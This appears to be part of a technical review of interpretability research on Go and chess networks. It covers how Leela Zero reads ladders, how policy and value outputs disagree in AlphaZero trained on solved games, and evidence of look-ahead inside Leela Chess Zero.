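These weights apply only to the last step of the computation. The value head gives at least a little weight to every channel, and Du did not measure how much its direction overlaps with the policy head's directions. Earlier blocks might also compute just once that a group of stones will die, then add the consequences to the trunk in two forms, one for each head. Researchers have to intervene before the last layer to find out whether the outputs share such a computation.

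### Reading ladders

Du made such an intervention with a tactic called a ladder. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, and the defender extends them by one stone to escape. The attacker renews the threat from the other side, and this repeats until the stones have zigzagged diagonally to the edge of the board, where the defender runs out of room and loses them all. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the defender can connect to it and escape.

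The right move at the start of a ladder can therefore depend on a stone that the ladder reaches only many moves later, which makes ladders a natural test of look-ahead. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than other basic Go knowledge. *ELF OpenGo* reports that its network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladder information as part of its input, while Leela Zero has to compute it.

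Du generated 50 pairs of boards with Black as the attacker and to move. In each pair, only one board had a breaker. Without a breaker, Leela Zero's policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7%. With one, the probability was 3.4%. (These figures come from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.)

Du then patched activations from each board with a breaker into a run on the matching board without one. The effect of a patch is

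(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to reduce the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaced only 1,805 numbers.

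The information in channel 118 appears almost as early as possible. Each residual block can move information at most two points in any direction, so in Du's example, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the point where Black would play. The channel's activations differ sharply between the two boards by layer 4.

The network seems to have too few layers to simulate the ladder move by move. A ladder takes eight moves, four by each side, to advance two points diagonally, while a single block can carry information that far. The network could more quickly check whether the defender has a stone somewhere along the diagonal. Du's next test supports this explanation. Moving one black stone to remove the ladder completely changed the policy but barely changed channel 118. The channel therefore seems to encode a fact about the current position that later layers use when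 they also detect a ladder.

Two other results suggest learned patterns more than a general procedure. Leela Zero judged ladders much less accurately when the starting sequence was shorter or longer than the two lengths in Du's data. Du attributes this to the rarity of long ladders in training, since players almost never play ladders out. The network also has a separate breaker channel for each of the four diagonal directions. This is weaker evidence, because convolutional networks don't treat these directions as equivalent by design, so the network would have to learn any method separately for each one.

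Du identified 154 layer-channel pairs that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. After the first five layers, the information spreads over much of the network. Some of the later layers may do something closer to look-ahead, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, found that networks trained specifically to find stones caught in ladders could recognise ladders of about ten points with only three or four residual blocks. Networks that learned only to predict human moves didn't acquire this skill. Wu suspected that good players seldom start a ladder that fails, so their moves reveal little about which ladders work. Adding a second head to identify ladders did not solve the problem. In a small network, the two heads competed for the shared trunk's limited capacity, and the network read long ladders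 well only if Wu reduced the weight on move prediction so far that its moves became worse.

### What scoring the value output would test

Du measured the effect of each patch only on the policy. The effect on the value is also worth measuring, because channel 118 is in the shared trunk and could affect both heads. If patching it also moved the value most of the way towards its level on the board with a breaker, both outputs would depend on the same early feature. If the value hardly changed, the value output either gets the information in some other way or does not depend on the ladder.

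Du's pairs of boards would need some changes for this. A board with a breaker has an extra white stone, which may improve White's prospects for reasons unrelated to the ladder. A fairer comparison would put the extra stone on the ladder's path in one board and just off it in the other. The ladder would also have to be large enough to decide the game, or the value output would barely depend on whether the ladder worked.

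The measurement should come before the tanh step. If the breaker lowers the input to this step from 3 to 2, the final value falls only from 0.995 to 0.964, and someone who looked only at that value might conclude that the breaker hardly mattered.

Even a large effect on both outputs wouldn't show that the network plans, since both could simply depend on whether a stone is on a diagonal.

### Territory in a network trained only on moves

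In 2017 Wu visualised the activations of a small Go network that he had trained only to predict the next move in human games. One feature closely resembled a map of the territory each player was likely to own at the end, although the network had never received a score or a result. Wu thinks this helps to explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from combining its policy and value networks, since learning to predict moves can produce the main feature that a basic value prediction needs.

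A policy plausibly needs such a map because a player gains little from a move in an area that already belongs securely to one side, so good moves tend to be where ownership is still uncertain. The value output needs the same map but has to add up the points. If Black will own 184 of the 361 points and White 177, White wins by half a point after the usual compensation of 7.5 points. If one of White's points went to Black instead, Black would win. Who owns a settled point in a far corner could therefore decide the result without changing where either player should move next.

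The policy also needs some information about the total. Wu notes that strong players prefer simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind. KataGo has layers that summarise each channel over the whole board and pass the summary back to every point. Removing these layers from the trunk and most of the policy head made training take about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength.

KataGo's training provides further evidence that the two outputs benefit from shared features. Its network learns to predict the winner, the final score and who will own each point. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. Removing the score and ownership targets made training take about 1.65 times as long. Wu measured this with a search program that used both outputs, so the targets may have helped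 mostly by improving the values.

The overlap appears to be large but uneven. Learning to predict moves seems to teach a Go network much of what it needs to judge who is winning. However, the evidence from the 2017 network is a visual resemblance, and Wu did not test whether its policy depended on the territory feature. Training a network only on game results would do less to teach it where to play, because it could predict the winner from a rough map of territory even if it could not find the move that secures the last contested group.

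## Contradictions between policy and value in small solved games

Go is too large to solve, so nobody can check a Go network's value output against the true value of every position. In a solved game, a program can work out the result of perfect play from any position. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three solved games, Tic-Tac-Toe, 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, and Connect Four. They found many positions where the policy and the value contradicted each other, which they called policy-value misalignment. AlphaZero's loss permits these contradictions because it has no term that compares the two outputs.

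### Perfect play with faulty values

Each Tic-Tac-Toe network had a shared trunk with two heads and trained on 500,000 games, with 25 search simulations per move. AlphaZero with search soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result. Tic-Tac-Toe has only a few thousand legal positions, so Grupen and colleagues could compare the value output with the true value in all of them.

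The value output was often badly wrong. If a position is a win (+1), a squared error above 1 means the network predicted a loss, and an error of 3.5 means it predicted −0.87, a nearly certain loss. Errors above 3 occurred in about 4% of positions, according to figures in the thesis that includes this work, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023). The errors were largest in positions rarely or never visited during training.

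A program can play perfectly with such values partly because it avoids the positions where they are wrong. The search also corrects many errors, especially near the end of a game. From a Tic-Tac-Toe position with three empty squares, there are at most 15 possible move sequences, including unfinished ones. A search with 25 simulations can follow most of them to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and the value output is not needed.

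In longer games, the search usually stops before the end, but it averages the value estimates of many positions. Silver and colleagues argue that errors therefore tend to cancel. Averaging should help less if the network misjudges many similar positions in the same direction.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that their largest networks for Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, predicted endgames better than smaller networks did. But these networks predicted openings less accurately and played worse. Neumann and Gros argue that accurate endgame values add little because even an unguided search can solve those positions by brute force.

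### Measuring the contradiction

To measure misalignment, Grupen and colleagues derive a second policy from the value output. Let w(m) be the network's value for the position after move m, from the point of view of the player making the move. The value-derived policy is

q(m) = exp(w(m)) / Σ_b exp(w(b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. This formula, a softmax, turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Three moves with values of 0.8, 0 and −0.6 get probabilities of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15.

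The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the search policy π from q:

D(π‖q) = Σₘ π(m) · ln( π(m) / q(m) )

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the search favours moves to which q gives little probability. If the search gives the three moves above 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the divergence is 0.28 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

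Grupen and colleagues describe misalignment as a policy output that favours a winning move while the value output predicts that the current position is lost. Their formula instead uses the search policy and the values of the next positions. It could therefore miss the fault they describe in a network that misjudged the current position but judged all the next ones correctly.

The two larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so Grupen and colleagues searched for positions where the network was inaccurate. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move with the lowest search probability. This led to positions that were probably rare in training. They kept the endgame positions in which the squared value error was above 1.

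| | 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions selected | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| The same, after both remedies | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Average divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| The same, after both remedies | 0.327 | 0.425 |

The divergences of 1.41 and 0.975 are therefore averages over positions chosen for their bad values. They don't measure how often the policy and value conflict in ordinary play.

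### Two changes to training

The first remedy, value-informed selection, changes how the program picks moves in training games. With a fixed probability it draws a move from the search policy as usual, and otherwise from the value-derived policy q. If the value output for a position is too high, the program will sometimes play towards that position, and the result of the game can then correct the estimate.

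The second remedy, value-informed symmetric augmentation, uses the fact that a mirrored or rotated Tic-Tac-Toe board has the same value as the original. In Connect Four the discs fall, so only left–right mirroring preserves the value. For each training position, the program makes several transformed copies, some with the players' pieces swapped, and computes the value output for all of them. It stores the original and the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. If the original gets 0.6 and two mirror images get 0.5 and −0.3, at least one estimate must be wrong, and the program adds the copy with −0.3 to its training data.

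In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, using both remedies halved the average divergence, and the share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell to 0.6%. The lower divergence came from value-informed selection, while both remedies improved the values. Training took no more games than before, and in Connect Four the program reached optimal play sooner.

On the selected positions in the larger games, the divergence fell by 76% and 56%, but the value estimates remained poor. Their average squared error stayed above 1, the threshold Grupen and colleagues had used to pick out bad predictions. Any newly trained network would probably also improve somewhat on these positions, because they were chosen for the old network's mistakes. This selection effect matters less in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, where three separately trained networks had all misjudged the selected positions.

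### A perfect network does not score zero

The values lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax can make the best move at most e², or 7.4, times as probable as the worst. Consider an empty-board-sized choice of nine moves, of which one wins and eight lose. With perfect values, the winning move gets

q = e / (e + 8e⁻¹) = 0.48

A perfect player always chooses the winning move, so its divergence is −ln 0.48, or 0.73 nats, even though its policy and values agree completely. This calculation and the table below are original to this report and do not come from Grupen and colleagues. The table assumes that the search puts all its probability on one move, which is the only winning move in the first and last columns.

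| Legal moves | Perfect values | All moves have the same value | Values exactly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 1.95 | 3.81 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 4.10 |

The scores after the remedies, 0.327 and 0.425, are close to the lowest possible scores for four and five legal moves. Endgame positions have few legal moves, so the remaining divergence might contain hardly any real contradiction.

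The scores before the remedies are also hard to interpret. In a lost position, every move loses, so perfect values are the same for all moves. If there are four moves and the search settles on one, the divergence is 1.39, close to the average of 1.41 that Grupen and colleagues found in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe. That score could therefore come from bad values in won positions or from good values in lost ones. The selected positions certainly had large value errors, because a solver supplied the true values, but these were errors in the value of the current position, while the divergence depends on the values of the positions that follow.

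A control experiment in ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe adds to this doubt. Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero on games that began from random positions, so that its training covered the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They concluded that accurate values do not guarantee alignment. Another explanation is that the measure gives a higher divergence when the search is decisive, even if the values are right.

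The divergence can also fall without any change in the values. In the example with nine moves, the divergence would be zero for a search that gave the winning move only 48% and spread the rest over losing moves.

Dividing the values by a small constant before the softmax would nearly remove the problem. With a constant of 0.25, the lowest possible score for nine moves falls from 0.73 to 0.003. The 9×9 Go agent described earlier divides its action values by 0.03 for a similar purpose. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that in Gumbel search, a variant of AlphaZero's search, the multiplier on the values grows with the number of visits because averages over more visits are less noisy. However, a sharper softmax also turns small errors in the values into large divergences.

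It may be simpler to count how often the search's top move also has the highest value. Ruoss and colleagues chose the highest-value move when they made AlphaZero play from its value output alone. Another check, from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), compares a chess engine's evaluations of a position before and after the move it recommends. After correcting for the change of sign, the two evaluations should be equal, so the difference would be zero for a perfect engine.

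### Playing without the search

The measure compares the value output with a policy that search has already improved, partly by using that same value output. A high divergence may mean only that looking further ahead changed the result of the one-move comparison. A test of the network itself would compare the value estimates with the raw policy output.

Grupen and colleagues didn't report that divergence, but they tested how well the policy output plays without search. Grupen reports that performance dropped considerably when they replayed the Tic-Tac-Toe matches this way. The network trained with both remedies did much better in this test, though still not perfectly. Grupen concludes that the network depends on the search, because the policy output only has to be good enough for the search to find the right move.

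Some of the drop may come from the program sampling its moves from the policy output instead of always playing the most probable one. A player that gives sound moves 95% of the probability at each of four critical turns will still make at least one bad move in about 19% of games. Always playing the most probable move would distinguish positions where the policy output gives a bad move the highest probability from those where it gives one only some probability.

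### Evidence from other networks

No one seems to have published a replication or correction of the divergence figures, but other researchers have confirmed the pattern in the value errors. Neumann and Gros compared value outputs with a Connect Four solver and found that the error rose as positions became rarer. Larger networks made smaller errors. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with rarity, so the value output was least accurate in the positions where a search could most easily make up for it.

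*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports much weaker play in Connect Four. Its AlphaZero matched a perfect solver on 78.5% of moves in self-play, but on only 33 of 56 randomly generated positions. It made mistakes in all 60 of its games. These results are compatible with the optimal play that Grupen and colleagues report, because their network trained on 7.5 million games and this one on about 14,000. The solver also ranks faster wins higher, so some winning moves count as mistakes, while AlphaZero's training doesn't reward speed.

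In the same 60 games, players won from 14.4% of the positions that were lost under perfect play, because their opponents made mistakes. A value output trained on such games learns to predict a win where the true value is a loss. Its predictions could then be accurate for the games the program plays but wrong under perfect play. Kong and colleagues also trained the policy output on the solver's moves. The program then matched the solver more often, at 84.9%, but the share of lost positions that it won rose to 17.4%, so better moves did not make the results a more reliable guide to true values.

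In chess, the policy output can be wrong when the value output is right. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position where Leela Chess Zero's policy output gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, while its value output correctly rated the right move as winning, with a probability of 90.3%. In another position, the policy output misdirected the search, which missed a forced mate even after examining more than a million positions. These examples were hand-picked, and Sandmann and colleagues found close agreement between the two outputs of a chess network. The examples still show that search can't always correct the network's errors.

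### Contradictory outputs from shared features

The policy and value heads can contradict each other even if they depend on the same feature. Suppose a trunk has one unit, h₁, that is 1 when the player can complete a line, and another, h₂, that counts the opponent's threats. The policy head scores the winning move as 3h₁, and the value head computes tanh(2h₁ − h₂). In training, h₂ is seldom above 1, so when the player can win, the value is usually at least tanh(1), or 0.76. In a position with four threats, the policy head still picks the winning move, but the value is tanh(−2), or −0.96.

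Both heads use h₁ here, but the value head gives too much weight to h₂ in a position unlike those it trained on. Grupen and colleagues' networks also had a shared trunk, and their largest errors were in unfamiliar positions, so their contradictions could have arisen this way. Grupen and colleagues did not examine the activations. Patching h₁ in the example would change both outputs and reveal the common feature, which comparing the outputs alone could not do.

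The contradictions are also weak evidence about look-ahead. Grupen and colleagues show Tic-Tac-Toe positions where the policy output picks an immediately winning move while the value output predicts a loss. To find a winning move, a network only has to recognise a line in the present position with one empty square and the player's own marks on the others. These contradictions are therefore consistent with a network that looks ahead only for its policy, but also with one that doesn't look ahead at all.

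## Look-ahead inside a chess network and the two outputs that read it

Researchers have examined the trunks of chess networks to find out whether the networks look ahead, because comparing their outputs can't show this. They first used probes on AlphaZero and later intervened on Leela Chess Zero. In both networks, the policy head and value head share a trunk, so the same experiments can test whether both heads depend on the same look-ahead.

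### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's trunk

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for chess concepts on each of the trunk's 20 layers. The concepts included simple facts, such as whether the player is in check, and components of the evaluation function in the chess engine Stockfish 8, such as mobility and king safety. In a well-trained network, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

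One of the concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Probe accuracy for this threat rose throughout the trunk, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. The probe shows that the trunk encodes a fact about a possible future move. But as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, probes measure correlation, so this result doesn't show that either output depends on the threat.

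In all 12 positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search will play it out. AlphaZero's trunk therefore seems to count some captures before they happen, although an attacked queen is easy to recognise from the present position.

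To relate the value output to human concepts, McGrath and colleagues approximated it as

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c lists the position's scores on six Stockfish concepts and w their fitted weights. Material became important after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the weights converged to roughly the values that chess players conventionally give the pieces.

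These weights show which concepts vary with the value output, but not which ones the value head uses. Probe accuracy for threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use such concepts for further computation and don't pass them directly to the heads. They did not fit the policy output to the same concepts, so their results can't show whether the two outputs depend on different concepts.

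### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of specific future moves in Leela and intervened on the activations that seemed to encode them. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. It learned from an earlier Leela network's search results.

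Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input, so altering a position would have required creating a matching history. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues first fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the principal variation is at least three moves long. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the player's second. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

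- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves when it received the position in which the move was due.
- The weaker network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, which made the continuation reasonably predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 might encode the rook's move before White moves the knight.

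For patching, Jenner and colleagues used a program to generate a few hundred altered positions per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. From those that passed their filters, they used the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

### Tracing the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at one layer at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct first move. In early layers, the square with the alteration had the largest effect. In middle layers, the square where the third move lands became unusually important. In late layers, the largest effect came from the square where the first move lands, which the policy head uses to score that move.

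At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison figure was 0.55, even though the researchers took the largest effect among all the remaining squares for each puzzle.

The landing square of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look worse.

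Information on h4 can affect the score of the knight move only if it reaches one of the knight's squares. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the 360 heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect on the policy output.

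In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. In many puzzles, however, removing the weight made little difference, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

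Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's landing square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but it could no longer use these heads to compute what the rook would attack.

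The test used only puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move has consequences that still need analysis. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This result is probably the study's best evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move as well as its location.

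Jenner and colleagues based their bilinear probe on L12H12. Let h_y be the activations on square y and h_t those on the first move's landing square. The probe gives each square the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where U, V and c are learned, and then converts the scores into probabilities for where the third move lands. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. But the probe receives the first move's landing square, and Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles with predictable continuations. A weaker trained network would have been a harder comparison than an untrained one, since it could show how much of the accuracy comes from ordinary chess patterns.

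### The same interventions scored on the value output

All of these effects are on the policy output. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's log odds of a win. They report broadly similar results, mostly as charts.

| Experiment | Effect on the policy output | Effect on the value output |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's landing square | 1.88 at layer 10 | Similar overall pattern |
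| Intervening on L12H12 | Largest of any head | 0.49, about as large as for the policy |
| Patching L14H3 | Does not stand out | Larger than L12H12's |
| Blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Broadly similar |

A fall of 0.49 would lower a 50% chance of winning to 38%. The two outputs differ mainly in the effect of L14H3, a head near the end of the trunk. Jenner and colleagues give no exact figure for this effect, but the colour scale in their value chart extends to 1.0, compared with 0.4 in the policy chart. L14H3 may therefore affect the value about twice as much as L12H12 does. They did not investigate what information L14H3 carries.

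In a winning position, log odds can make a small change in the predicted result look large. If the chance of a win falls from 99% to 98%, the log odds fall by 0.70, which is more than the effect of L12H12.

### Does one look-ahead serve both heads?

Jenner and colleagues expected the results to carry over because the heads are small and the trunk does most of the computation. That is a good reason to expect overlap, but it doesn't show that the heads use the look-ahead in the same way. The value head's first step discards most of the dimensions on each square, so the trunk could contain a plan that affects only the policy.

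The value measurements make it unlikely that only the policy used look-ahead on these puzzles. If that were so, patching the third move's square should hardly have changed the predicted result.

The choice of puzzles limits what else one can conclude. Because only one move keeps the advantage, a change that refutes this move usually makes the position worse too. In the example, whether the rook can give mate on h4 determines whether the knight sacrifice is correct and whether White is winning. Patching h4 could therefore disrupt two separate computations that depend on that square.

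The result for L12H12 is more informative. The policy head can use information about h4 only after it reaches one of the knight's squares, but the value head receives input from all 64 squares. If the value head obtained the future move directly from h4, blocking the transfer to g6 would matter little. Since the same intervention also lowered the value, the value output seems to depend partly on computation that happens after the information reaches g6. This favours a shared look-ahead, at least in the puzzles where this route matters.

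Even then, the trunk could pass on the conclusion in two forms, such as "play the knight to g6" for the policy head and "White is winning" for the value head. L14H3 might help produce the second form, or it might add information about something unrelated to the tactic, such as material.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found both policy and value features in the last trunk layer of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer's computation with a large dictionary of features, only 30 of which are active on a square at once. One last-layer feature is active on the square where the network's preferred move lands (99.2% of its sampled activations fit this description). Another is active all over the board when the predicted value is above 0.8 (89.9% of its sampled activations fit).

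This is consistent with the trunk representing the move and the predicted result in separate features by the last layer. However, Lin and colleagues analysed effects only on the policy output. They labelled the value features by when they were active and did not test whether changing them changes the value output. Separate features in the last layer could also come from either one look-ahead or two.

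Researchers could test this in L12H12, whose output on each square has only 32 dimensions before the network adds it to the trunk. They could find the direction within those dimensions that most affects the probability of the correct move, then change the activations only along it. If the predicted result also changed, both outputs would probably depend on the same information. If a different direction controlled the predicted result, L12H12 would be carrying separate information for each output.

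A reader of Jenner and colleagues' blog post about the work proposed training a network with two outputs, one for the best move and one for whether the position contains a forced checkmate. Researchers would remove one tactical pattern from the second output's training data only. If the network can look ahead, the second output should still recognise checkmates that use this pattern, because the network can find the moves and assess the final position. Jenner expected this to work for a very narrow pattern but was less sure about a broad class of checkmates, and thought it was less likely to work if the two outputs shared less of their computation.

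Success would therefore be evidence of shared computation, but it would not prove look-ahead, because a shared trunk might recognise the missing pattern as similar to other checkmates without computing any future moves.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Diogo Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz used the same version of Leela and scored every intervention on the policy output, so the results do not show how far ahead the value output depends on future moves.

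Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands where the first move did, usually because it captures the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three landing squares differ. The first two moves share a landing square in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

L12H12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles, but in 123 puzzles no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also contributes more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in other five-move puzzles. The network therefore doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for every tactic.

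For five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square usually affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong when the opponent's second reply captured on the third move's square and the fifth move landed elsewhere, and weak when the fifth move landed on the same square as that reply. The same ordering appeared for the third move in shorter puzzles, which suggests that Leela reuses some mechanisms at different depths.

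The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz considers seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Cruz's probes also decoded the opponent's future moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little effect. Probe accuracy for future moves dropped sharply in the last layer, which Cruz attributes to the heads not needing those moves directly. If that is right, both heads use results that earlier layers computed from the future moves. Alternatively, the last layer may encode the moves in a form the probe can't decode.

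Jenner and colleagues examined only the correct line, so Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers alternatives. The test required puzzles with two plausible first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a predictable continuation. Only about 600 of more than 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's third move often made A's first move more probable, and vice versa. Leela therefore seems to represent how both lines continue. Attention head L12H12 carried information back along each line separately, with no sign of transfer between them.

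Leela could produce this result by evaluating each line independently in the trunk and leaving the comparison to the policy head. The policy head turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other moves' probabilities. If moves A and B have equal scores and no other move is plausible, each gets 50%. Lowering B's score by 1 raises A to 73%, even if nothing about A has changed.

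Lin and colleagues' results for BT4 support this account. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the sets shared about 3, and removing features that supported one move had little effect on those that supported the other.

This could be a simple form of choosing by value, but a policy score doesn't necessarily estimate the value of the resulting position. To test this, researchers could run the network on the position after each candidate move and compare the value output there with the features that supported the move. None of these studies did so.

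### Objections to the look-ahead evidence

The puzzles are highly selected, and Jenner reports that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions, where it may rely mainly on heuristics. The results therefore support the claim that Leela sometimes looks ahead but don't show how often. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzle filters without using the results of their interventions, so the selection is less likely to have created the effects.

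Their effects were also generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the one that links the third move to the first. The overall averages mostly reflect puzzles where the opponent immediately captures a sacrificed piece.

The study was also limited to puzzles that Leela solves, because a failed puzzle doesn't show which wrong line the network might be considering. This leaves open whether look-ahead causes the correct answers or merely accompanies them. Patching gives some evidence that it causes them, since disrupting the third move's square makes the correct answer less probable. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar, though somewhat smaller, effects in puzzles that Leela answers wrongly, so the signs of look-ahead don't depend on a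 correct final answer.

Jenner and colleagues use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search" because they did not test whether Leela compares lines. A network might examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line fails. Cruz's experiment makes it less likely that this is all Leela does, but results from 600 unusual puzzles are limited evidence that the network regularly searches.

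The hardest objection to answer is that Leela may recognise patterns that span several moves. The reader who proposed the training experiment gave the knight sacrifice as an example. The network could learn that a knight move to g6 often works when Black's king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4. Information on h4 would matter because the pattern depends on it, even if the network never represented the position after the rook moves there.

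Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. A rule might cover one arrangement of pieces, its mirror image, all similar rook mates, or a wider range of tactics. Jenner thinks Leela is somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to contribute to look-ahead in many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different depths also suggests a fairly general mechanism, although some types of puzzle did not fit.

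The reader wasn't persuaded and argued that true look-ahead should also handle combinations absent from training. Suppose the training data never included a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate, but the network had learned how bishops move and what checkmate is. It could still find the defence by following the moves, while a network with only specialised patterns would miss it. Testing this would require control over the training data, which experiments on an already trained version of Leela don't provide.

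BT4's results on checkmate puzzles don't establish whether it looks ahead or relies on learned patterns. Lin and colleagues report that its policy output alone solved 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. Limited look-ahead would explain the decline with depth, but longer combinations are also more varied, so learned patterns would probably cover them less well.

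Lin and colleagues also describe a position where BT4's policy gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a seemingly irrelevant white pawn raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. A reliable calculation one move deep would have found the mate in both positions. BT4's policy output therefore depends at least partly on heuristics that can outweigh a forced win, whatever look-ahead the network also performs.

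## Chess puzzles the network solves internally and then answers wrongly

Jenner and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela answers correctly, while Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that the same network answers wrongly even though an intermediate layer had ranked the correct move first. In the second group, the value output usually rates the position after the correct move as good for the player, which seems to contradict the policy's answer, but most of the contradiction disappears when both outputs receive the same position.

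### A policy for every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to obtain a policy for each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In their tournament between these policies, Elo rose slowly from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, then climbed to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 over the last three layers. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the intermediate policies ranked moves very differently from the final output until about layer 12.

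In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The move's probability is 45.7% after layer 0 and 88.3% after layer 12. It then falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where a losing queen retreat to c8 leads with 37.0%.

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles". They filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that the correct first move had to have the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Leela still had to find the player's later moves when given the positions leading up to them, so it can probably handle the winning line after the first move.

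This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, the researchers collected 23,601 puzzles that passed similar filters and that Leela answers correctly. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages, but ran the causal experiments on only one network.

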